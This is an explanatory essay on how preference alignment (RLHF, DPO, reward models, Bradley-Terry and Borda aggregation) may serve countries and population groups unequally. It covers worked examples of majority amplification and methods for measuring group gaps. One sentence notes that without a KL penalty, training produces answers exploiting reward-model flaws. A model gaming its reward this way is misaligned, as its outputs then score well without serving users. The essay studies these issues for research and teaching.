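# Does alignment generalise across cultures? Evidence on how well deployed language models serve different countries and population groups

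## What alignment to human preferences is, and what a gap between groups means

Alignment is training a language model to behave as people want. The term has a wider use in AI safety, but here it mostly means training a model on examples of good answers and on records of which of several answers people prefer. The people whose preferences are recorded come from few countries, while the finished models are available almost everywhere. Users in other countries may benefit less from the training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that alignment widened the accuracy gap between American English and other Englishes from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1.

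### How the training works

Developers first train a base model by feeding a neural network huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusting it until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. The base model can continue any text, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer it or may write more questions, since lists of questions also appear online.

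The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the base model to produce similar answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that developers rarely stop there because good written answers are expensive and because no single answer is right for qualities such as politeness or tone. Most people also find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

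Preference tuning relies on that easier judgement. A rater sees a request with two or more candidate answers and picks the best. Liu and colleagues take their example from PRISM, a public collection of ratings that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In it, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. Another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

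To learn from thousands of such choices, developers need to turn them into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $x$ for the request, $y_w$ for the answer that won, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $r$ for the score of an answer. The probability that a rater picks $y_w$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

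A reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that puts out a single number. They train it on $n$ recorded choices by making this loss as small as possible:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 1. The difference is 1, so the formula puts the probability of the user's actual choice at 0.73, and the pair adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the sum. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the pair would add 1.31, and training would raise the Ramaphosa score relative to the Zuma score. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same results as 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference.

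The same formula can be used in reverse, to estimate the difference in scores from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters prefer one answer, the best-fitting difference is about 1, and the 27 who disagreed affect only the size of that difference. The formula has no term for who made each choice. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters share one underlying preference.

With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to give answers that score well, minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

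$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the probabilities that the model in training assigns to answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those of the fine-tuned model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

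Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The best possible solution of the penalised problem above has a known form, and solving it for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the request, where $\beta$ is the old $\tau$ under a new name. That extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for the language model itself, for each pair:

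$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

DPO starts from the fine-tuned model and trains it to make the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. It is simpler to run than RLHF, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumptions, including the one about shared preferences.

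The comparisons can come from another model instead of people. Of the four chat models central to the study by Ryan and colleagues, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human choices. The other three learned from comparisons made by OpenAI's GPT-4, and presumably picked up some of the preferences it had acquired in its own training.

### Who the raters were, and what developers now disclose

When people compare responses, it matters who those people are. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that raters' judgements become the "human preferences" a model learns, although the project managers and clients above the raters often decide which values take priority.

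Kirk and colleagues compared five of the early studies that published details of their raters. Stiennon and colleagues worked on summaries, Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Bai and colleagues trained a "helpful and harmless" assistant. The other two are by Ganguli and colleagues and Glaese and colleagues.

| Study | Raters who gave their details | Country of residence | With a university degree |
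|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | US 60%, UK 7%, Philippines 7%, others 27% | 85% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 of 40 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, others 39% | 89% |
| Bai and colleagues | 28 | US 100% | 71% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 of 324 | US 100% | 64% |
| Glaese and colleagues | 533 | UK 100% | 100% |

Both studies had very few raters to represent human preferences. In the Bai study, 28 raters supplied more than 80% of the feedback. In the Ouyang study, the "others" were one resident each of Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Neither study recorded a rater aged 65 or over.

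The five studies in the table date from 2020 to 2022, so it can't be taken as a description of the people who rate answers for current models. Little public information exists about current raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure. One point covers how a company pays the workers who produce training data, where they are located and what protections they have. It is one of 12 points on how companies acquire data. The average score on those 12 was 31%, with IBM at 100%, OpenAI at 8% and xAI at 0%. Across all 34 points on what goes into a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Even a full score would reveal little about raters, because the index doesn't cover their age, schooling or first language.

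Little had changed by September 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The card confirms that workers on outside platforms still do "preference selection". The passage on these workers covers fair pay and safe working practices, but does not give their number, countries or demographics. The card also says that later training aims at the values in a written "constitution", so ratings are one of several influences, and outsiders cannot tell how much they matter.

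Commercial secrecy seems a likelier reason for this than practical difficulty. Raters are typically paid annotators who work through crowdwork platforms or contractors (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026), and researchers who recruit in similar ways publish basic facts about their raters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports 599 raters living in more than 20 countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, paid $28 to $90 an hour. These figures describe research datasets, so they can't substitute for figures on the data large developers use.

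### Three yardsticks

A gap between groups is a difference between populations in how well a model performs on a stated measure. Researchers use three main measures, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

A preference gap is a difference between groups in how much they like a model's answers. If users in one country rate the answers 80 out of 100 on average and users in another rate them 65, the preference gap is 15 points. To find a gap, researchers have to ask people how much they like the answers or observe which ones they choose.

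A service gap is a difference between groups in accuracy, refusals or completed tasks. Researchers can often measure it by checking answers against a key, without asking anyone's opinion. The Anthropic system card describes a service gap when it warns that "Output quality varies by language."

A model has a representation gap when its stated opinions match one population's more closely than another's. Suppose 60% of adults in one country and 93% in another agree with a survey statement, and the model assigns a 95% probability to "agree". The model is then 35 percentage points off for the first country and 2 points off for the second.

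One group can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model may answer English questions about the rules for ending a lease as accurately for a user in Lagos as for one in London, so there is no service gap. The Lagos user may still find the answer cold or long-winded and rate it lower. The same model's replies to survey questions about religion and family may also be much closer to those of Americans than of Nigerians. Ryan and colleagues observed such a split in several of their models, which got better at understanding Nigerian English during alignment while their survey answers moved closer to US opinion relative to Nigerian opinion.

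Their dialect result also shows that a gap can grow without the model getting worse for either group. In the cases where the gap grew most, alignment made the model more accurate for speakers of Indian and Nigerian English, but it improved accuracy more for Americans. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether one cares about the level of service or about equality, and readers cannot judge this from a study that reports only the gap.

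A population could also rate a model highly even though the model serves it badly. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their interests, for instance when they lack information. A rater who did not know who governs South Africa might well have liked the short, confident, wrong answer.

The representation gap is probably the hardest of the three to interpret. A model does not need to share the majority opinion of a user's country to fix a spreadsheet, and users in a minority there may not want the model to share it. The gap matters more when a model gives advice on contested questions or writes on a user's behalf.

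### Missing knowledge or alignment

A service gap may come from missing knowledge rather than from preferences. If the internet holds little text about a country's tenancy law, the base model will contain little information about it, and feedback on tone will not supply the facts. The remedy for missing knowledge is more text or a search tool, whereas fixing a gap caused by alignment requires different examples or different raters.

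Researchers can separate the effects of alignment from those of pretraining by giving the same test to a base model and to the aligned model built from it. All four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied were worse than their base models at finding answers in Bengali passages. The base models had evidently learned some Bengali, and alignment weakened that skill. The likely reason is a lack of Bengali in the fine-tuning data. One model's data had 71 Bengali examples among roughly 1.3 million, and another's had none.

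The test is less conclusive when the gap is small before alignment and large after it, because alignment may have revealed the gap rather than created it. A base model is poor at following instructions, so it may show no gap on a task simply because it fails nearly everyone. Once alignment makes the model able to do the task, differences in what the base model had learned about each group can affect the results.

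### Country, language and culture

Studies of these gaps group people by country, language or culture, and often wrongly treat the three as interchangeable. The Ouyang study had raters in Bangladesh but drew mainly on English speakers, so including those raters did little to align the model in Bengali. Americans, Indians and Nigerians can also get different results from a model when they all write to it in English.

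In PRISM, a participant's country can mean either country of birth or country of residence, and the choice affects which groups are represented. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38. Nineteen were born in Nigeria and nine in India, but none of them lived in their birth country at the time, so the dataset includes Nigerians only if participants are counted by birthplace. About 99% of the text is in English because the researchers recruited only fluent English speakers, so PRISM provides some evidence about people from many places but almost none about other languages.

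Culture is harder still to define, and researchers often use world regions instead. Kirk and colleagues caution against treating their own regions as cultures, because 94% of their Middle Eastern group came from Israel and everyone in their "Northern America" group outside the US was Canadian. Differences within a country can be just as large. Participants who described themselves in their own words gave 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. A finding about "Asia" or "the Middle East" may therefore be about people in one or two countries who sign up for online surveys in English.

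However people are divided into groups, some groups will have contributed no preference data to a given model's training. This raises the question of whether a model tuned to other people's preferences serves these groups as well as it serves the people who supplied the data and, if it doesn't, whether remedies that work for groups in the data help those outside it at all.

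## Why learning from pooled preferences can serve groups unequally

Even groups that supplied preference data can be badly served. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for who made each choice, so training combines conflicting choices into one score. The tuned model then favours the more popular choice much more strongly than the raters did as a whole.

### Two groups, two answers

Suppose someone asks for advice about a family quarrel, and raters choose between a blunt answer, X, and a more tactful one, Y. Group A makes up 70% of the raters, and its members pick X with probability 0.8. Group B makes up the other 30%, and its members pick X with probability 0.1. The pooled rate for X is

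$$0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.1=0.59.$$

The reward model has to fit one number, the score difference $d=r(X)-r(Y)$. Its average loss per comparison is

$$L(d)=-0.59\log\sigma(d)-0.41\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d)-0.59$, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(d)=0.59$, which gives $d=\log(0.59/0.41)\approx 0.36$.

Next, the developer tunes the language model. Write $q$ for the probability that the tuned model gives X and $q_0$ for the probability that the starting model did. With only two answers, the penalised RLHF objective is, up to a constant,

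$$q\,d-\tau\left[q\log\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right].$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}+\frac{d}{\tau}.$$

If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the first term on the right is zero. A penalty weight of $\tau=0.1$ multiplies the score difference by ten, to 3.64. The odds in favour of X are then about 38 to 1, so the tuned model gives X about 97% of the time.

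The raters' odds for X were 0.59 to 0.41, and training raised them to the tenth power. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general rule that training raises the odds to the power of one divided by the penalty weight, which also holds for DPO. They put the usual weights between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is typically between 10 and 100. At a weight of 0.1, if 80% of raters prefer an answer, the model gives it 99.9999% of the time.

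Before tuning, members of either group would have picked the model's answer over the alternative half the time. After tuning, members of group A would pick it 78% of the time and members of group B 12% of the time.

The outcome depends heavily on who the raters are and on the penalty weight. The table shows how often the tuned model gives X when training again starts from even odds.

| Group A's share of raters | Weight 1 (same as the pooled rate) | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
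|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 59% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 45% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 31% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The model's behaviour reverses when group A falls to 57% of raters. Near that point, a small change in recruitment is enough to cause the reversal, and a smaller penalty makes it sharper. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave X only 2% of the time, the same 70/30 ratings and a weight of 0.1 would raise X to just 44%.

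### Hidden differences and the Borda count

With more than two answers, it is harder to tell whose preferences will prevail. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out the general case. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not included in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. One example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need the money.

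They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. In an election under this rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. For model answers, the Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to a rival:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

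*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against its rivals. When the loss is at its minimum, the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer must equal its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same ordering.

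A Borda winner may not be most people's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although a majority prefers blue. If all three blue supporters falsely ranked red last, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have the same incentive to misreport.

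The Borda count can also produce a different ranking from average benefit. Suppose each group in the worked example follows its own Bradley-Terry model. Group A's preference for X is worth log 4, or 1.39, and group B's preference for Y is worth log 9, or 2.20. If group A makes up 60% of raters, average benefit slightly favours Y (0.4 × 2.20 = 0.88 for Y, against 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83 for X). The pooled votes still favour X by 52 to 48, and the tuned model gives X 69% of the time.

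More data of the same kind would not correct this. A pooled rate of 59% for X could come from two opposed groups or from one population in which everyone picks X 59% of the time, and anonymous votes do not show which. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit using only such votes.

The Borda count also depends on which rival answers the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the response options as candidate answers. They could change the Borda ranking in 20% of the questions by changing only how often each option appeared as a rival. The top option changed in 136 questions. If the candidate answers are too alike, the comparisons may also leave out what a group wants.

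### Every rule involves a value judgement

A developer might hope to find a fairer voting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) look for guidance in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, concerns rules for ranking three or more options. Arrow required a rule to produce a consistent collective ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place that option higher, and the order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences determine the ranking whatever everyone else prefers. Every other rule violates at least one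 condition, usually the last.

The winner can depend on what it gives up. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called P, Q and R.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

Under the Borda count, R wins with 25 points to Q's 24 and P's 20. Under instant runoff, R drops out because it has the fewest first places, and P then beats Q by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head results. Majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, which is a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest result (P over Q) and Q wins. The same votes produce three different winners, and they don't show which method is right.

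Arrow's theorem does not apply to the two-answer example, but the developer still has to decide how often the model should give each answer. Always giving X would match the choices of 80% of group A and 10% of group B, or 59% of all raters. Giving each answer half the time would match 50% of each group. A developer who cared most about the worst-off group would choose this, although the overall average would be nine points lower than if the model always gave X. Giving X 59% of the time, in proportion to the votes, would match 55% of group A and 43% of group B. The developer can calculate these percentages from the ratings, but choosing between the outcomes requires a judgement about how to weigh the groups.

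The argument has limits because RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect how the classic theorems carry over, as Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. Halpern and colleagues name two differences. A reward model has to score answers and requests that no rater ever saw, and the tuned model's behaviour ultimately matters rather than the ranking. The argument also doesn't show that the Borda count is a bad choice. Halpern and colleagues note that it tends to favour answers that few people strongly object to, which may suit an assistant that millions of people share, although critics complain that it rewards blandness.

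### When pooling is harmless

Pooling does little harm when the groups prefer the same answer. If group B chose X 60% of the time instead of 10%, X would make up 74% of the pooled choices and the tuned model would almost always give X. A preference gap would remain, since 80% of group A and 60% of group B would choose X, but switching to Y would make both groups worse off.

Pooling also does little harm when disagreement is mostly random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches average benefit if raters' departures from the average are distributed the same way for every answer. Careless clicking might meet that condition, but a cultural difference probably would not, because it affects some answers far more than others. When disagreement is error, going from 59% to 97% is an improvement because the model stops giving an answer that raters chose by mistake.

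How developers collect labels also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows majority preference when only one rater judges each pair. An answer that a majority prefers to each alternative then ranks first, as blue does in the colour example. This protects majorities from the odd results of the Borda count but does not help group B.

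A real reward model scores all answers with one set of parameters, so improving its fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that even when every rater prefers one answer to another, such a model can score the preferred answer lower. The proofs use specially constructed cases and do not show how often this happens.

### Telling the model who is asking

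Conitzer and colleagues suggest recording relevant characteristics of raters and giving them to the reward model along with the request, so that its scores can depend on who is choosing. In the worked example, this removes the conflict between the groups. The language model would give group A X and group B Y almost every time, matching the choices of 80% of group A and 90% of group B.

However, the developer has to know the rater's group during training and the user's group when the model answers. Sometimes the request itself is enough to infer the user's group. A reward model can learn that people who write in Spanish prefer one kind of answer and people who write in English another, but it can't distinguish a user in Lagos from one in London if both type the same English sentence. And if a group supplied no ratings, knowing that a user belongs to it doesn't help without some assumption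 about how that group's preferences relate to those of other groups.

Members of each group also still disagree with one another, and training amplifies the majority's preference in the same way. The one in ten members of group B who would choose X would now almost never get it. Splitting the groups further leaves less data for each. Halpern and colleagues also warn that tailoring answers to individuals may narrow the information they see and reinforce what they already think.

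Less information than a full profile may be enough for some purposes. With one comparison per person, we cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Shirali and colleagues showed that knowing which choices came from the same rater allows a partial correction to DPO.

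The researchers also tested whether fuller information would help. They simulated three types of rater, preferring long, short and medium-length texts, and trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on the simulated choices. With anonymous data, the reward model agreed with the true average preference on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. The gain is modest, and real groups differ in ways that are much harder to simulate than a preference for length.

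### Other ways of training

Several recent papers examine whether a different training method would do better. Slocum and colleagues attribute much of the amplification to the penalty, because one weight controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. They propose a separate weight for each. At one setting, their method reproduces the raters' proportions, so X would appear 59% of the time in the example. In their experiments, however, too much variety reduced quality, and an intermediate setting worked best.

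Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that each rater's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1. Here, $\eta$ stands for how reliably raters pick the answer that benefits them more. If every rater makes one comparison, for any method there is some population for which the best possible average benefit is at least about $\eta/2$ times what the method achieves. At $\eta=10$, a rater who gains 0.1 more from one answer picks it 73% of the time, and this minimum ratio is about 5. For large $\eta$, the worst case for RLHF is at least twice as bad as this minimum, and can be far worse when the model must stay close to its starting point. Typical losses may be much smaller. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues whose title calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian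 Aligner".

An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum. Instead of using scores, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. But a high average does not protect minorities. In the worked example, Nash learning without a penalty would always give X, since X wins 59% of the votes, and group B would do slightly worse than under RLHF.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* when they applied the underlying voting rule to a choice between whole models. Using votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, the rule picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse for users writing in some languages. A mix of four models raised the lowest win rate among the language groups.

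A more capable reward model would not solve this problem either. Dong and colleagues consider three answers where two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. To fit each result, a reward model must score the preferred answer log 2 higher than the other, so the differences around the cycle would add up to 3 log 2. For any actual set of scores, they must add up to zero. A less detailed reward model may treat two of the answers as the same and so avoid the cycle, but a more detailed one distinguishes them and cannot fit all three results. In tests on three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

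### How much real groups disagree

None of these results measures how much real groups disagree. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 are invented, and less extreme values would remove most of the harm. The 97% figure is the exact solution to an idealised problem, which actual training only approximates.

Existing preference data often cannot supply the missing numbers. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset from the Bai study, and say that researchers attribute much of it to random error. Two raters would differ on the same pair 37% of the time if each picked the better answer about 76% of the time, which would need no remedy. The same rate would result if about 76% of raters always chose one answer and 24% always chose the other, which would be a lasting conflict. The figure also can't be used to infer much about differences between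 countries, because the known raters all lived in the United States. To estimate real values for the two groups, researchers need to know who the raters are and have members of each group compare the same answers.

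## How differences between groups are measured

The simplest way to look for a preference gap is to split the votes by group and calculate a result for each. If a model wins 60% of its comparisons among raters in Kenya and 50% among raters in Japan, the apparent gap is 10 points. Chance alone can produce a gap that large, and so can differences in what people ask about or how they use a rating scale.

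### Small samples

The standard error of a win rate $p$ based on $n$ independent votes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 100 votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. The difference in win rate between two groups with 100 votes each has a margin of about 14 points, because both estimates are uncertain. Halving either margin requires four times as many votes.

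These figures assume that every vote comes from a different person. If ten people cast ten votes each, and votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 votes contain about as much information as 53 independent votes.

Rankings are even less stable. Suppose one model beats another 52% of the time in every country. The weaker model has about a 31% chance of winning a majority in a sample of 100 votes, so a study with 100 votes from each of ten countries would typically find about three where the order appears to reverse. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 PRISM participants were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly. Rankings for individual languages can rest on even less data. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) ranked 52 models for any language with at least 50 votes. At that minimum, each model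 appears about twice on average.

Even with a large sample, rankings can be unstable if the leading models are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a small open model. A change in rank can therefore reflect a tiny change in score, so studies that report only ranks by group are hard to interpret.

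### Partial pooling

Researchers with few votes from a group could use the group's own result, which is noisy, or the overall result, which ignores any real difference. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{estimate}=w\,\bar{y}_{\text{group}}+(1-w)\,\bar{y}_{\text{overall}},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+s^2/t^2}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of a single vote and $t^2$ is the variance of the true win rates across groups. For a win rate near 50%, $s^2$ is 0.25. If true rates typically differ from the overall rate by 5 points, $t$ is 0.05 and $s^2/t^2$ is 100. A group with 50 votes then gets a weight of 50/(50 + 100), or one third. If the model wins 62% of the votes in that group and 50% overall, the estimate is 54%. With 900 votes, the weight would be 0.9 and the estimate about 61%.

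Researchers estimate $t$ from the data. If each group has 50 votes, sampling error alone gives the observed win rates a variance of 0.25/50, or 0.005. If the observed win rates have a variance of 0.0075, the remaining 0.0025 is the estimate of $t^2$. If their variance is 0.005 or less, the estimate of $t$ is zero and every group's estimated win rate is the overall rate. The estimate of $t$ is unreliable when there are only a few groups.

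Partial pooling can make much better use of limited data. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied it to individual PRISM raters, who each use the rating slider a little differently. Correcting for each rater separately took about 20 ratings per person to predict new ratings as well as a single correction for everyone. With partial pooling, five ratings per person were enough to predict better than the single correction, but the method made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

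Partial pooling can also hide real differences between groups. If the group with 50 votes really differs by 12 points, partial pooling shrinks the estimated difference to 4. A small estimated gap for a small group is therefore weak evidence that the group is well served. For an unseen population, $n$ is zero, so the estimate is the overall average and any difference is assumed to be zero rather than measured.

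*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses a more elaborate version for HUMAINE, in which US and UK participants compare chat models. Each model has an overall score and separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, so one person's votes inform several estimates. The adjustments are added together, so the method cannot capture a preference found only among, say, older Asian conservatives.

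### Weighting to the census

The people who rate models often differ from the population in age, education and other ways. Suppose a model wins 70% of votes from people under 35 and 50% from everyone else. If 60% of the raters are under 35, the overall win rate is 62%. If only 30% of adults in the census are under 35, weighting the votes to match the census gives 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50, or 56%. Two countries with identical preferences at every age could have different unweighted win rates only because the study recruited younger people in one of them.

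Petrova and colleagues applied census weights to their group adjustments. Kirk and colleagues instead recruited samples that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the recruitment platform offered these only for the UK and the US.

Weighting makes results less certain when a few people count for a lot. If a group makes up half the population but only 10 of 100 raters, the weighted result is about as precise as one from a random sample of 36 people. Weighting also works only if the raters resemble the rest of their group. Sixty-year-olds who take online studies may be unusually comfortable with technology, and age weights can't correct for that. Nor can weighting represent a group that has no raters.

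### Different groups ask about different things

Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on requests for advice and 40% on coding requests, and that these rates are the same in every group. In group A, 80% of requests are for advice and 20% are about coding. In group B the proportions are reversed. The overall win rates are then

$$0.8\times 60\%+0.2\times 40\%=56\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\times 60\%+0.8\times 40\%=44\%.$$

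The 12-point gap comes entirely from what the groups ask about. If researchers compare the groups within each topic, or give both the same mix of topics, the gap disappears. The gap still affects users, because people in group B prefer this model's answers less often. The remedy would be to make the model better at coding. Collecting more preferences from group B about advice would not help.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) calls the request a confounder because it influences both which answers appear and which one the rater prefers. This is a concern in PRISM, where participants chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and that Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. They warn that such differences can distort comparisons between models. HUMAINE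 participants also chose their topics. Each message went to both models, so the comparison is fair for that participant, but one group could still ask harder questions than another.

Adjusting for topic works only if the groups' topics overlap. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) simulated two kinds of rater, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, and told the reward models which kind had made each choice. In the extreme case, the training data paired helpfulness raters only with ordinary requests for help and harmlessness raters only with prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. When the researchers then swapped the prompts between the two kinds of rater, the reward models predicted fewer than 55% of choices correctly, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved once the training data included some prompts of both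 types for each kind of rater. By the same logic, if one country's raters ask only about coding and another's only about family life, no statistical adjustment can show how their preferences would compare on the same requests.

### Different uses of the rating scale

Many studies collect scores instead of votes. In PRISM, participants rated answers on a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which gave a score from 1 to 100. If raters in one country give an average score of 80 and raters in another give 65, the second group may like the answers less, or it may just avoid the top of the scale.

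Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, illustrate the problem with three imaginary countries and a nine-point scale. People in country B have stronger feelings than people in country A, but both groups choose 6 on average because people in B use the middle of the scale for a wider range of feeling. People in country C feel the same as those in B but choose 8 because they prefer the ends of the scale.

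Ulitzsch and colleagues also reanalysed a study of 45 countries in which reported experiences of love first rose with economic development and then fell. Once they allowed for differences in how readily people chose extreme answers, the coefficient for this curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14. Its 95% interval included zero, so the data no longer clearly supported the curve, though they did not rule it out. No correction method is clearly best, so they recommend trying more than one.

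Some people also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Clusters of cultures* cites evidence that this is more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. It is also more common among older and less educated people, so a difference in who was recruited can look like a difference between countries. According to *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, Americans may choose the ends of a scale more often than people from some other cultures. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* points out that extreme answers also increase the spread of scores and weaken correlations, so they can affect more than the averages.

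This evidence comes from surveys of attitudes, values and health, and it is unclear how far it applies to ratings of chatbot answers. Raj found that PRISM raters used the slider in considerably different ways, but that demographics explained little of the variation. The only reliable effect was of gender on a rater's baseline, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between regions in PRISM. However, everyone in that dataset spoke English and came from the same recruitment platform, so differences in slider use between countries could be larger elsewhere.

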